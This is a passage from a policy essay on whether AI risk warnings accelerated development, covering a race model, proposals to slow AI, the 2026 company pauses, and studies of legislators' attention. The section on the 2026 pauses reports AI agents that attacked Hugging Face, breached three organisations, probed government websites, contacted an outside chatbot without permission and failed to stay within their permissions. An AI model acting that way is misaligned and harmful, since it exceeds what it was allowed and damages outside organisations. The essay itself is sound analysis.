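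None of this proves that *Superintelligence* led to OpenAI. Musk gave a different origin in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was seeking more than $150 billion, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so he had a reason to stress how idealistic its founding was. OpenAI's lawyer said he was bitter about losing a power struggle. The emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them before they fell out.

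Altman later gave some of the credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned about superintelligence for years. On 3 February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", as the newsletter Smoking Robot records. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, adds that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman knew first-hand why he had started the company, but he was also teasing one of its critics, so "more than anyone else" shouldn't be taken literally.

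### Would it have happened anyway?

DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI. If he was even roughly right, research on advanced AI would have continued without OpenAI.

But DeepMind's history doesn't show what would have happened without warnings, because the warnings may have helped DeepMind too. Alton writes that Yudkowsky helped introduce its founders to their first funder. That funder was the investor Peter Thiel, who had also supported Yudkowsky's work, as Gizmodo notes. An investor who takes warnings about superintelligence seriously has accepted that superintelligence is possible, which few investors believed in 2010.

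Building AGI was still an unfashionable goal when Altman began recruiting. Fortune (2025) reports that he told Bloomberg people in 2014 had been afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. This suggests that a laboratory with OpenAI's aims might not have appeared for some years if its founders hadn't been unusually worried or ambitious.

But OpenAI probably didn't add many researchers to the field at first, because its recruits already had other offers. One had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, according to a February 2016 email from co-founder Greg Brockman. More immediately, OpenAI made employers compete harder for researchers. On launch day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to the whole team. OpenAI then raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000.

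OpenAI's largest effect on the pace came later, through ChatGPT, which made Google hurry to release a chatbot and helped attract money to the whole field. The warnings therefore probably sped up AI through OpenAI, but nobody can say whether by months or years. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, so the pattern wasn't unique to OpenAI.

### A model of the race

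*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

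A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, and the maximum is 2. What happens depends on how much they know:

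- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Both choose total safety. A small cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half the size of the cut. But the team already expects to win half the time, and its AI would then be more dangerous by the full size of the cut. The gain and the loss cancel out. The stronger team wins, and there is no disaster.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** In equilibrium each chooses a safety level of half its capability, because a weaker team has more need to take risks. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25 percent chance of disaster.
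- **Each team knows both capabilities.** The stronger team can afford a safety level of only 0.4, the gap between them. If it chose 0.5, the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. It would do so, because even a small chance of success is better than a certain defeat. The chance of disaster is 60 percent.

Knowing a rival's position sometimes lowers the risk. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, a leader who knew this would be far enough ahead to choose total safety, while one who knew only its own capability would still choose a safety level of 0.75. But close races are common enough that public information makes this contest more dangerous on average. The table applies the paper's formulas to all possible capabilities, keeping the maximum at 2.

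| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

Alarm can push a real race towards the dangerous end of this table. OpenAI's founders added a team to the race, and their fear of DeepMind is a good example of enmity. Publicity about each new model also lets rivals see how far behind they are. But some of these effects depend on the other numbers. Adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low.

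The results also depend on strong assumptions. In the model, only one team can win, and coming second is worth no more than coming last. Precautions always slow a team down and never help it sell a product, whereas real customers may avoid an AI they can't trust. Each team knows exactly how much danger it is creating. In reality, developers might learn from a warning that their work is more dangerous than they thought, and the model cannot represent that benefit.

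The model also leaves out government. Suppose a regulator in the example above enforced a minimum safety level of 0.7. The weaker team could then score no higher than 0.4, so the stronger team could choose total safety and still win with a score of 0.5. If both teams believed the rule would be enforced, it would remove the 60 percent risk. Alarm that produces such a rule can make the race safer even after attracting more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, build trust or agree to take more care than the equilibrium allows.

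### The case that slowing down is possible

Altman's email of May 2015 took it almost for granted that nobody could stop AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without much thought. In her view, they approached enormous technical problems with enthusiasm but treated the difficulty of getting people to cooperate as a reason to give up. She points out that societies have held back other technologies with obvious uses, such as human cloning. In the 1970s, biologists also paused some genetic engineering experiments while they worked out safety rules.

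Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, also questions whether AI development is an arms race, since the eventual winner may be the AI itself rather than one of the competing sides. A developer who believes that has little reason to hurry, even if a rival is ahead.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues already assumes that a disaster would be worth nothing to any team. The teams still take risks because they don't want to lose to each other. Fear of AI in general should therefore make developers more careful, while fear of a particular rival should make them hurry. Musk and Altman had both fears in 2015, and they responded by founding a competing lab, OpenAI.

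Human cloning was easier to give up than AI would be, because it never promised companies billions of dollars in revenue. Critics of a slowdown also worry about an "overhang". If chips keep improving while developers pause, models could improve very suddenly once training resumes. This objection is stronger against a short pause in training than against limits on the supply of chips and data centres.

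The first well-known attempt at a pause failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk and leading AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio signed it. The letter said that governments should impose a moratorium if developers didn't agree to one quickly.

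No leading developer announced a pause. Google said that May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Altman did say in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, and gaps between large training runs are normal. The letter attracted a lot of attention but gave no company a reason to stop while its rivals carried on.

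### The company pauses of 2026

Developers did pause some of their work in the summer of 2026. The table lists the main events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, discloses an attack on its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own AI agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests |
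| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on its Astra model that doesn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot without permission |
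| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a much broader pause for its most capable models |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause came about a month after the Hugging Face attack and before the loudest public alarm, which began in September. OpenAI started its largest run on 28 August, two days after it and outside investigators published reports on the attack, which would have been a strange time to end the pause if bad publicity had been the main reason for it. The dates fit better with OpenAI stopping to fix its controls and resuming when it thought they were good enough.

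Publicity may still have contributed. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI couldn't have handled it privately. AI company employees also published an open letter in July. Companies may take their employees' demands more seriously than the public's, because rivals would gladly hire those employees, but the attack happened the same month, so the letter's effect can't be isolated.

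Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. Its models had breached the first of the three organisations in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), but the company disclosed this only at the end of July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) then reported that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outsiders and paused some training. The breaches didn't cause an immediate pause. Anthropic may not have noticed them at first, or the Hugging Face attack may have made the company take the breaches more seriously.

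The summer's partial pause was more striking because Anthropic had loosened its own rules earlier that year. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February the company dropped a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This matches the race model, in which the leading team can risk being cautious only when it is far ahead. The pause suggests that a serious incident can sometimes outweigh the fear of falling behind, at least for a few weeks.

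OpenAI's September pause is a better test of public pressure. By 12 September, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the speed of AI development a major news story. Altman agreed that developers needed to control the pace. But OpenAI announced its broad pause only after the incident of 20 September, and the Press Trust of India attributes the pause to that incident.

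The Associated Press instead links the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI disclosed those incidents only hours before the pause became public. A company has good reason to announce a remedy when it admits something embarrassing, so the incidents and the expected publicity probably both contributed to the pause.

Comparing 2023 with 2026 also suggests that incidents matter more than alarm alone. The 2023 letter warned mainly of future harms and produced no pause. In 2026 the companies could point to specific failures and to the training or testing that needed to stop. But the models had also become far more capable by then, so the companies might have been more cautious even without the incidents.

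The August pauses slowed AI only slightly. OpenAI began giving customers access to Astra on 3 September, less than a week after its largest run started. The September pause was broader, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, it shelved the October release of an updated Astra after internal safety tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

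### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics think companies publicise the dangers of AI to make their products look powerful. An opinion article in Mint makes this charge about the news of 2026. It argues that AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public but had too few examples of AI producing quick returns for investors. Frightening stories attract more attention than pleasant ones, and a story about AI agents breaking into a company also shows investors how capable the agents are. Companies that admit to the problem first look responsible enough to be trusted with solving it.

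The article compares this with the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook data. It argues that the scandal promoted Facebook to advertisers by suggesting that the platform could sway voters, which made the company's $5 billion fine something like an investment.

There is good evidence that at least some of the fear was sincere. Altman and Musk wrote to each other about the danger in 2015, when they had no AI product to sell and no reason to expect anyone else to read their emails. The attack on Hugging Face was real, and the company disclosed it. OpenAI also delayed its own training and gave up revenue by shelving a model it could have sold, which makes publicity a less likely motive. The article claims that these stories avoid blaming any particular company, but the headline it opens with names OpenAI.

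Sincere people can still use a warning to their advantage. OpenAI's founders thought carefully about publicity from the start. In November 2015, Musk advised Brockman to write the launch announcement partly for the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. In court in 2026, Musk argued that keeping AI away from anyone trying to make money from it was the only way to stop it from killing everyone. He later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

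A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its warnings against independent evidence, but it doesn't make them false. An honest warning can attract investors just as well as a cynical one, and so could also speed up AI. Bostrom's attention hazard therefore doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The Mint article gives no evidence that investors paid more for AI companies because of the frightening news. To find out, a researcher would have to separate investors' reaction to the danger from their reaction to the capabilities revealed at the same time.

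### Restrictions on data centres

Voters can slow AI down by making data centres harder to build, even if no developer agrees to pause. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Texas has also paused data centre approvals, which could matter more than most local measures because so much of the industry is building there.

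Alarm about AI was only part of the reason. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects, so the 56 percent could include both people worried about electricity bills and people worried about human extinction. Much of the proposed federal legislation deals with the concern about electricity bills. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from energy costs linked to data centres. Another bill would make operators disclose how much energy and water they use.

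Local opposition to data centres and concern about advanced AI can reinforce each other. William Lawrence, who won a seat in the House of Representatives for a Michigan district, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. A resident who objects to a data centre's noise or water use may never have thought about superintelligence, but a successful objection still delays the data centre.

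Unlike a voluntary pause, a local ban applies to every company that wants to build in the area. Developers can still move a project to another state or country, or get more out of the data centres they already have. Delays will be longest for those that can't easily find enough electricity elsewhere. The votes of November 2026 are unlikely to affect the most capable models before 2028, because it takes a long time to build a data centre and then train and test a model.

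## Do policymakers follow public attention?

Voters can sometimes block a data centre themselves, but most rules for AI have to come from legislators. Very few studies have measured whether legislators respond to public attention to AI. The most detailed one covers 2017 to 2019, long before AI became an election issue. It found that members of the US Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public also posted more about it, but it doesn't show that the public caused the increase.

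### Five million posts about AI

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compares what the public, Congress and the press wrote about AI over those three years. Schiff collected 4.9 million Twitter (now X) posts with the hashtag #AI to represent the public, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles containing the words "artificial intelligence".

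He then searched these texts for words that belong to three frames. Words like "privacy", "bias" and "unemployment" counted towards an ethics frame, "economy" and "invest" towards an innovation frame, and "China" and "arms race" towards a competition frame. A text could fit several frames or none.

| Source | Total | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
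| Posts by members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because a long article is more likely to contain one of the words. The innovation list also included everyday words such as "rise" and "potential". Schiff checked 1,000 public posts and 1,000 congressional posts by hand, and his word lists scored between 0.81 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. He didn't check the articles this way.

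Schiff expects people who use the hashtag #AI to be younger, better educated and more often male than the general public. Many of them probably work with AI or sell it, which may be why nearly four times as many of their posts fitted the innovation frame as the ethics frame.

AI was a minor subject in Congress at the time. Of the 612 members who posted on Twitter, 291 mentioned it, and it accounted for about one in 750 of their posts.

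### Did the public or Congress move first?

Schiff first tested whether the weekly numbers rose and fell together, after correcting for long-term trends. When public posts rose by one standard deviation (roughly the amount by which a number typically differs from its average), members of Congress published 1.49 more posts about AI in the same week. Schiff calculates this as a 22.4 percent increase on a normal level of 6.66 posts a week. But 1,477 posts over three years is about 9.5 a week, which would make the increase nearer 16 percent.

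The table shows the increases Schiff reports for each frame. The *p*-value in brackets is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if no link existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Subject | Increase in Congress's posts when public posts rise | Increase in Congress's posts when New York Times articles rise |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% (0.003) | 13.1% (0.024) |
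| Innovation | 20.2% (0.015) | 18.0% (0.012) |
| Ethics | 13.1% (0.149) | 13.6% (0.079) |
| Competition | 3.7% (0.733) | 3.7% (0.736) |

In the other direction, when Congress posted more, the public posted only 2.4 percent more. Schiff takes this imbalance as a sign that the public influences Congress and not the reverse.

The percentages are weak evidence of that, because they depend on how much each number normally varies. Congress can easily go from six posts one week to eight the next, an increase of a third, whereas a total of 31,000 public posts rarely changes by a third. The *p*-values for the two directions are almost identical (0.003 and 0.002), as we would expect if the test had simply detected that both numbers rose in the same weeks.

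The delay between public and congressional posts would be more informative, but it was too short to measure. When Schiff used only public posts from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. If the public did influence Congress, it mostly did so within days. Weekly totals can't show whether a senator's post responded to a burst of public posts or set it off.

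### Vector autoregression

Schiff's second method, vector autoregression, predicts several series of numbers at once from the past values of all of them. With only two series, Congress's posts (*C*) and the public's posts (*P*), and a delay of one week, the equations are:

*C* this week = *a*₁ + *a*₁₁ × (*C* last week) + *a*₁₂ × (*P* last week) + *e*₁

*P* this week = *a*₂ + *a*₂₁ × (*C* last week) + *a*₂₂ × (*P* last week) + *e*₂

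The constants *a*₁ and *a*₂ set the normal levels, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the changes the equations don't predict. The coefficient *a*₁₁ measures how far a busy week in Congress tends to follow another busy week, and *a*₁₂ measures how much last week's public posts improve the prediction for Congress. If *a*₁₂ is clearly above zero and *a*₂₁ is not, the public leads Congress.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that *a*₁₁ and *a*₂₂ are both 0.5, *a*₁₂ is 0.2 and *a*₂₁ is 0. We count Congress's posts individually and the public's in thousands, both relative to their normal levels, so the constants disappear. In the first week, the public publishes 10,000 more posts than usual.

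| Week (invented numbers) | Extra public posts | Extra posts by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.5 |

Congress's extra posts eventually add up to eight. If Congress had published the extra posts first, the public's number wouldn't have changed, because *a*₂₁ is 0. Researchers call this kind of calculation an impulse response.

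Schiff's version included the New York Times as a third series and used the two previous weeks. Like his first method, it showed the public leading Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. Public posts explained 9–10 percent of the variation in Congress's posts, and New York Times articles explained another 4–5 percent. Congress and the newspaper together explained only 1–2 percent of the variation in the public's posts.

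This seems to conflict with the finding that posts from earlier weeks had no significant effect. One possible reason is that Schiff used "orthogonal" impulse responses. When two series jump in the same week, this technique normally attributes the shared movement to whichever series the researcher placed first in the model. Some of the public's apparent lead may therefore come from weeks when both series rose together.

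Schiff warns that his first set of results "cannot safely be interpreted causally" because an outside event could have affected both the public and Congress. He doubts that many such events bring AI to politicians' attention except through the media and the public. But when the White House announced its American AI Initiative in February 2019, for example, AI enthusiasts and members of Congress both had a reason to post on the same day.

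He repeated the analysis for individual members of Congress and again found a link with public posts. But his estimates for the most active members are hard to believe, because they imply that 42 members who often posted about AI together added 5.45 posts a week, while Congress as a whole added only 1.10.

### Why not on ethics?

During these years, the share of AI posts by members of Congress that used the ethics frame grew from almost zero to about half, while among the public it grew only from 5–6 percent to 8 percent. Most of Congress's growing interest in AI ethics must have come from somewhere other than #AI posts, perhaps from journalists, researchers or campaigners.

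Schiff suggests that politicians may listen only to messages they already like, or that this part of the public cared more about innovation. The public may also have had some influence on ethics, but there were too few posts to detect it. His estimate for ethics is only 0.2 posts a week below his estimate for innovation, a gap well within the margin of error. It is safer to conclude that the study found no clear effect on ethics than that Congress ignored the public.

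The result for AI in general is more surprising. In 2019, Barberá and colleagues studied 100 policy topics and found that the general public didn't lead Congress, although, as Schiff notes, more attentive groups and a party's own supporters had a modest influence. People who post about AI week after week are closer to an attentive group than to the general public, so the two findings may be compatible.

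Even when officials take up an ethical concern, they may not involve the public in addressing it. In his earlier study of 63 federal AI documents, Schiff found almost universal calls for public participation, but most of the specific recommendations relied on experts from industry or government. Officials also tended to justify measures on trust and transparency by saying these would encourage people to adopt AI.

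### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe the field experiment on US state legislators mentioned earlier more fully in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators, randomly assigning each legislator one of six messages.

Some messages told a story. One was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral information and linked to fact sheets. A control message only described the think tank and linked to its website. Every message invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

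The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control message, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. The researchers concluded only that stories were as effective as expert information.

These percentages are relative to the control group, so the number of additional offices could be small. For example, if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the control message, a 34 percent increase would mean three or four more.

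Legislators engaged with ethical messages as much as with economic ones, regardless of party, according to Schiff and Schiff's later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Engagement was much higher in legislatures with more staff and resources. It was also higher in states that had not yet passed AI legislation, which suggests advocates have the most influence before politicians have formed a view.

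The interest in ethics can be consistent with the Twitter study because the settings were very different. A legislator may ignore a hashtag and still open an email from a think tank about a wrongful arrest. Campaigners who want action on AI ethics may therefore do better by writing to politicians directly than by waiting for public discussion to reach them.

The experiment didn't test whether legislators respond to public attention, since the messages came from an organisation and nobody else needed to know about them. It does show that a good story can get a legislator to look at AI when few voters are asking about it.

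Coverage can also affect policy by changing what voters want. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a survey experiment on this link with a representative American sample. The researchers randomly varied both the content of a message about AI and who delivered it. The messages dealt with racial bias in automated decisions, job losses from automation, and the social effects of language models, the technology behind chatbots.

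Varying a message and the speaker's party separately is useful because news coverage usually presents them together. A voter who reads a senator's warning about job losses may react to the warning or to the senator's party. If the party matters more, extra coverage could divide voters along party lines without increasing overall support for regulation.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

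Some critics worry that the most frightening stories about AI lead policymakers to the wrong problems. They argue that people have limited attention, and that a story about machines wiping out humanity is more gripping than one about biased hiring software, so it takes up space in the news and in politicians' minds. Governments then prepare for a disaster that may never happen and do less about harms that people already suffer. Some critics add that this suits technology companies, presumably because it keeps the discussion away from their current products.

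The worry that dramatic AI risks distract from more immediate ones is older than ChatGPT. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that it's easy to tell vivid stories about artificial general intelligence, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A committee of Britain's House of Lords also said that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

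*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, raises the related objection that wealthy countries' concern with extinction can draw attention away from harms elsewhere, such as the misinformation Kenya had already experienced before modern chatbots.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* defends the opposite view, that one concern about AI usually strengthens another. Someone who becomes worried about losing control of AI may also become more willing to believe that a chatbot can harm a child.

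In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

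Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. Headlines about existential risk raised their ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But the headlines didn't consistently make participants less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, the headlines made them think AI was slightly more capable of causing these harms. In all groups of the third and largest experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

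One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing multiple hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, and after they corrected for this the *p*-value was 0.051. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which included 4,800 people, so the effect in the second may have been a fluke.

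In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes described the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants read a few headlines in one sitting, so the study can't show what months of coverage would do.

A more serious limitation is that participants can give both extinction and job losses ten out of ten, while a legislative committee has to divide limited time between them. If a committee holds six hearings on AI a year and devotes two to extinction, four remain for everything else. If alarm about extinction persuades its chair to hold ten hearings, however, present harms could get more time than before. The experiments make it less likely that warnings distract individuals, but the effect of warnings on a legislature depends on whether they increase the total time it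 spends on AI.

AI's share of state bills has plenty of room to grow. Langehennig and Roney, in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, identified 3,124 bills that clearly concerned AI in a collection of about 1.45 million state bills, or about 0.2 percent. But introducing a bill is much easier than finding time to debate it, so the number of bills is a poor measure of how legislators divide their time.

A better test would track hearings and new laws on problems such as bias and privacy after a burst of warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and compare them with those on subjects unrelated to AI. For example, in May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings distract legislators, work on bias and privacy should have slowed in the following months.

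Some campaigners have instead concluded that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend emphasising jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work. But they wrote in November 2025, before the alarm of 2026 gave extinction warnings a much larger audience.

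### Would the results be the same today?

The Twitter study covers a period when few voters cared about AI. Schiff cites the idea of "board room politics", in which officials and experts settle complicated issues that the public hardly notices. AI no longer fits that description, and members of Congress who ignore it may now lose votes, whereas ignoring #AI posts in 2018 carried very little risk. If so, public attention should have more influence today than it did then.

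Organised interests also have more influence. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that political committees that favour lighter AI regulation are spending record amounts against state candidates who want stricter rules. It also describes a private group chat in which Democratic state legislators exchange draft bills and compare notes on lobbying. A legislator who follows AI this closely may depend less on public discussion for information, and may fear a hostile advertising campaign more than angry posts.

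Party politics could change whose attention policymakers respond to. In the 2021 experiment, Democrats and Republicans both responded to ethical messages. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan, and uses a survey of 129 state legislators and debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine what could divide the parties. Research discussed in Grossmann's *Making AI policy* already finds that party control helps explain whether states protect consumers or promote the industry. If AI becomes a partisan issue, legislators may follow their own supporters and discount everyone else, which a count of all public posts would not show.

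A researcher who repeated the Twitter study today would also need new word lists. The ethics list included "safe", "fear" and "humanity" as well as "privacy" and "bias", so it would group tweets warning of extinction with tweets about the harms that critics say those warnings obscure. Electricity bills, which now matter to many voters who oppose data centres, don't clearly fit any of the three frames.

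More frequent news about AI would make it harder to tell whether public attention causes policymakers to respond. In 2018, a researcher could look for weeks in which the public began to discuss AI without an obvious event to prompt it. There were few such weeks in the autumn of 2026. Daily or hourly data would help show who reacted first, but politicians and the public would often still be responding to the same event.

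## What policy came of the attention of 2023 to 2025?

Politicians discussed AI far more after ChatGPT's release, and some governments acted within months. Most of their measures built on plans made before the publicity. The quickest measures did not need a vote in a legislature, which also made them easier to reverse.

### More hearings and bills, few federal laws

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative records of about 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the figure for 2016. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

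Federal laws didn't follow. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 117th Congress, which ended in January 2023, received 75 bills about AI and enacted six. The 118th, which sat for the next two years, received at least 150 and enacted none. It put some AI provisions into the annual defence act of December 2024, but these mainly concerned training, recruitment and the armed forces' own use of AI. Stanford HAI, using a different method, counts 392 bills over the same two years, four of which passed in 2024.

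The failure is less surprising given that Congress enacts only one or two of every hundred bills. At that rate, 150 ordinary bills would have produced two or three laws. A policy adviser told Carvão and colleagues that an idea typically needs two to five years to mature in Congress, so some proposals from 2023 could still succeed. By August 2026, however, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, included only one enacted law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 targets intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes.

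State legislatures were busier, passing 49 AI laws in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Legislators introduced more than twice as many AI bills in 2025 as in 2024, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*, so the number of bills grew much faster than the number of laws.

The 116 countries and territories that Stanford HAI searched passed more AI laws in 2022 than in any other year. They passed 30 in 2023 and 40 in 2024. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so it can't explain that year's record. Many legislatures were evidently working on AI before the public took much notice.

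### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence extinction statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a short statement might open up discussion.

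Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, covered the statement for the New York Times and put the number of signatories at more than 350. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) linked it to the pause letter of two months earlier and raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy. But a columnist in CNN's media newsletter complained, from impression rather than a count, that news organisations had treated the statement as "just another headline" and that some had left it off their homepages. AI stories had also become so common by then that a single one was unlikely to dominate the news for long.

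The British government responded quickly anyway. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the next day that it was looking at the issue very carefully, and on 7 June he announced an international summit on AI safety. The statement may have helped him justify the summit, but he had already discussed AI's dangers with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 24 May. That private discussion may have influenced him more than the headlines did.

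The British government had announced £100 million for its AI taskforce even earlier, in April 2023, mainly to help the country build and adopt its own advanced AI safely. In June it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Two months before, he had warned in the Financial Times about a race to "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce focused on testing the most capable models for dangers. Alarm about AI changed the taskforce's purpose, but the government had already decided to create it.

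The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, five months after Sunak announced it. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States founded its own institute the same month. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments pledged to set up institutes in Japan, Canada, South Korea and several other places. None of these steps imposed binding duties on developers, which helps explain why so many governments agreed so quickly.

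Labour kept the institute after winning the British election of July 2024, but cancelled £1.3 billion that the previous government had promised for technology and AI projects. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. This fits Downs's observation that organisations founded at the height of concern tend to outlast that concern, even if their aims shift.

### Biden's executive order

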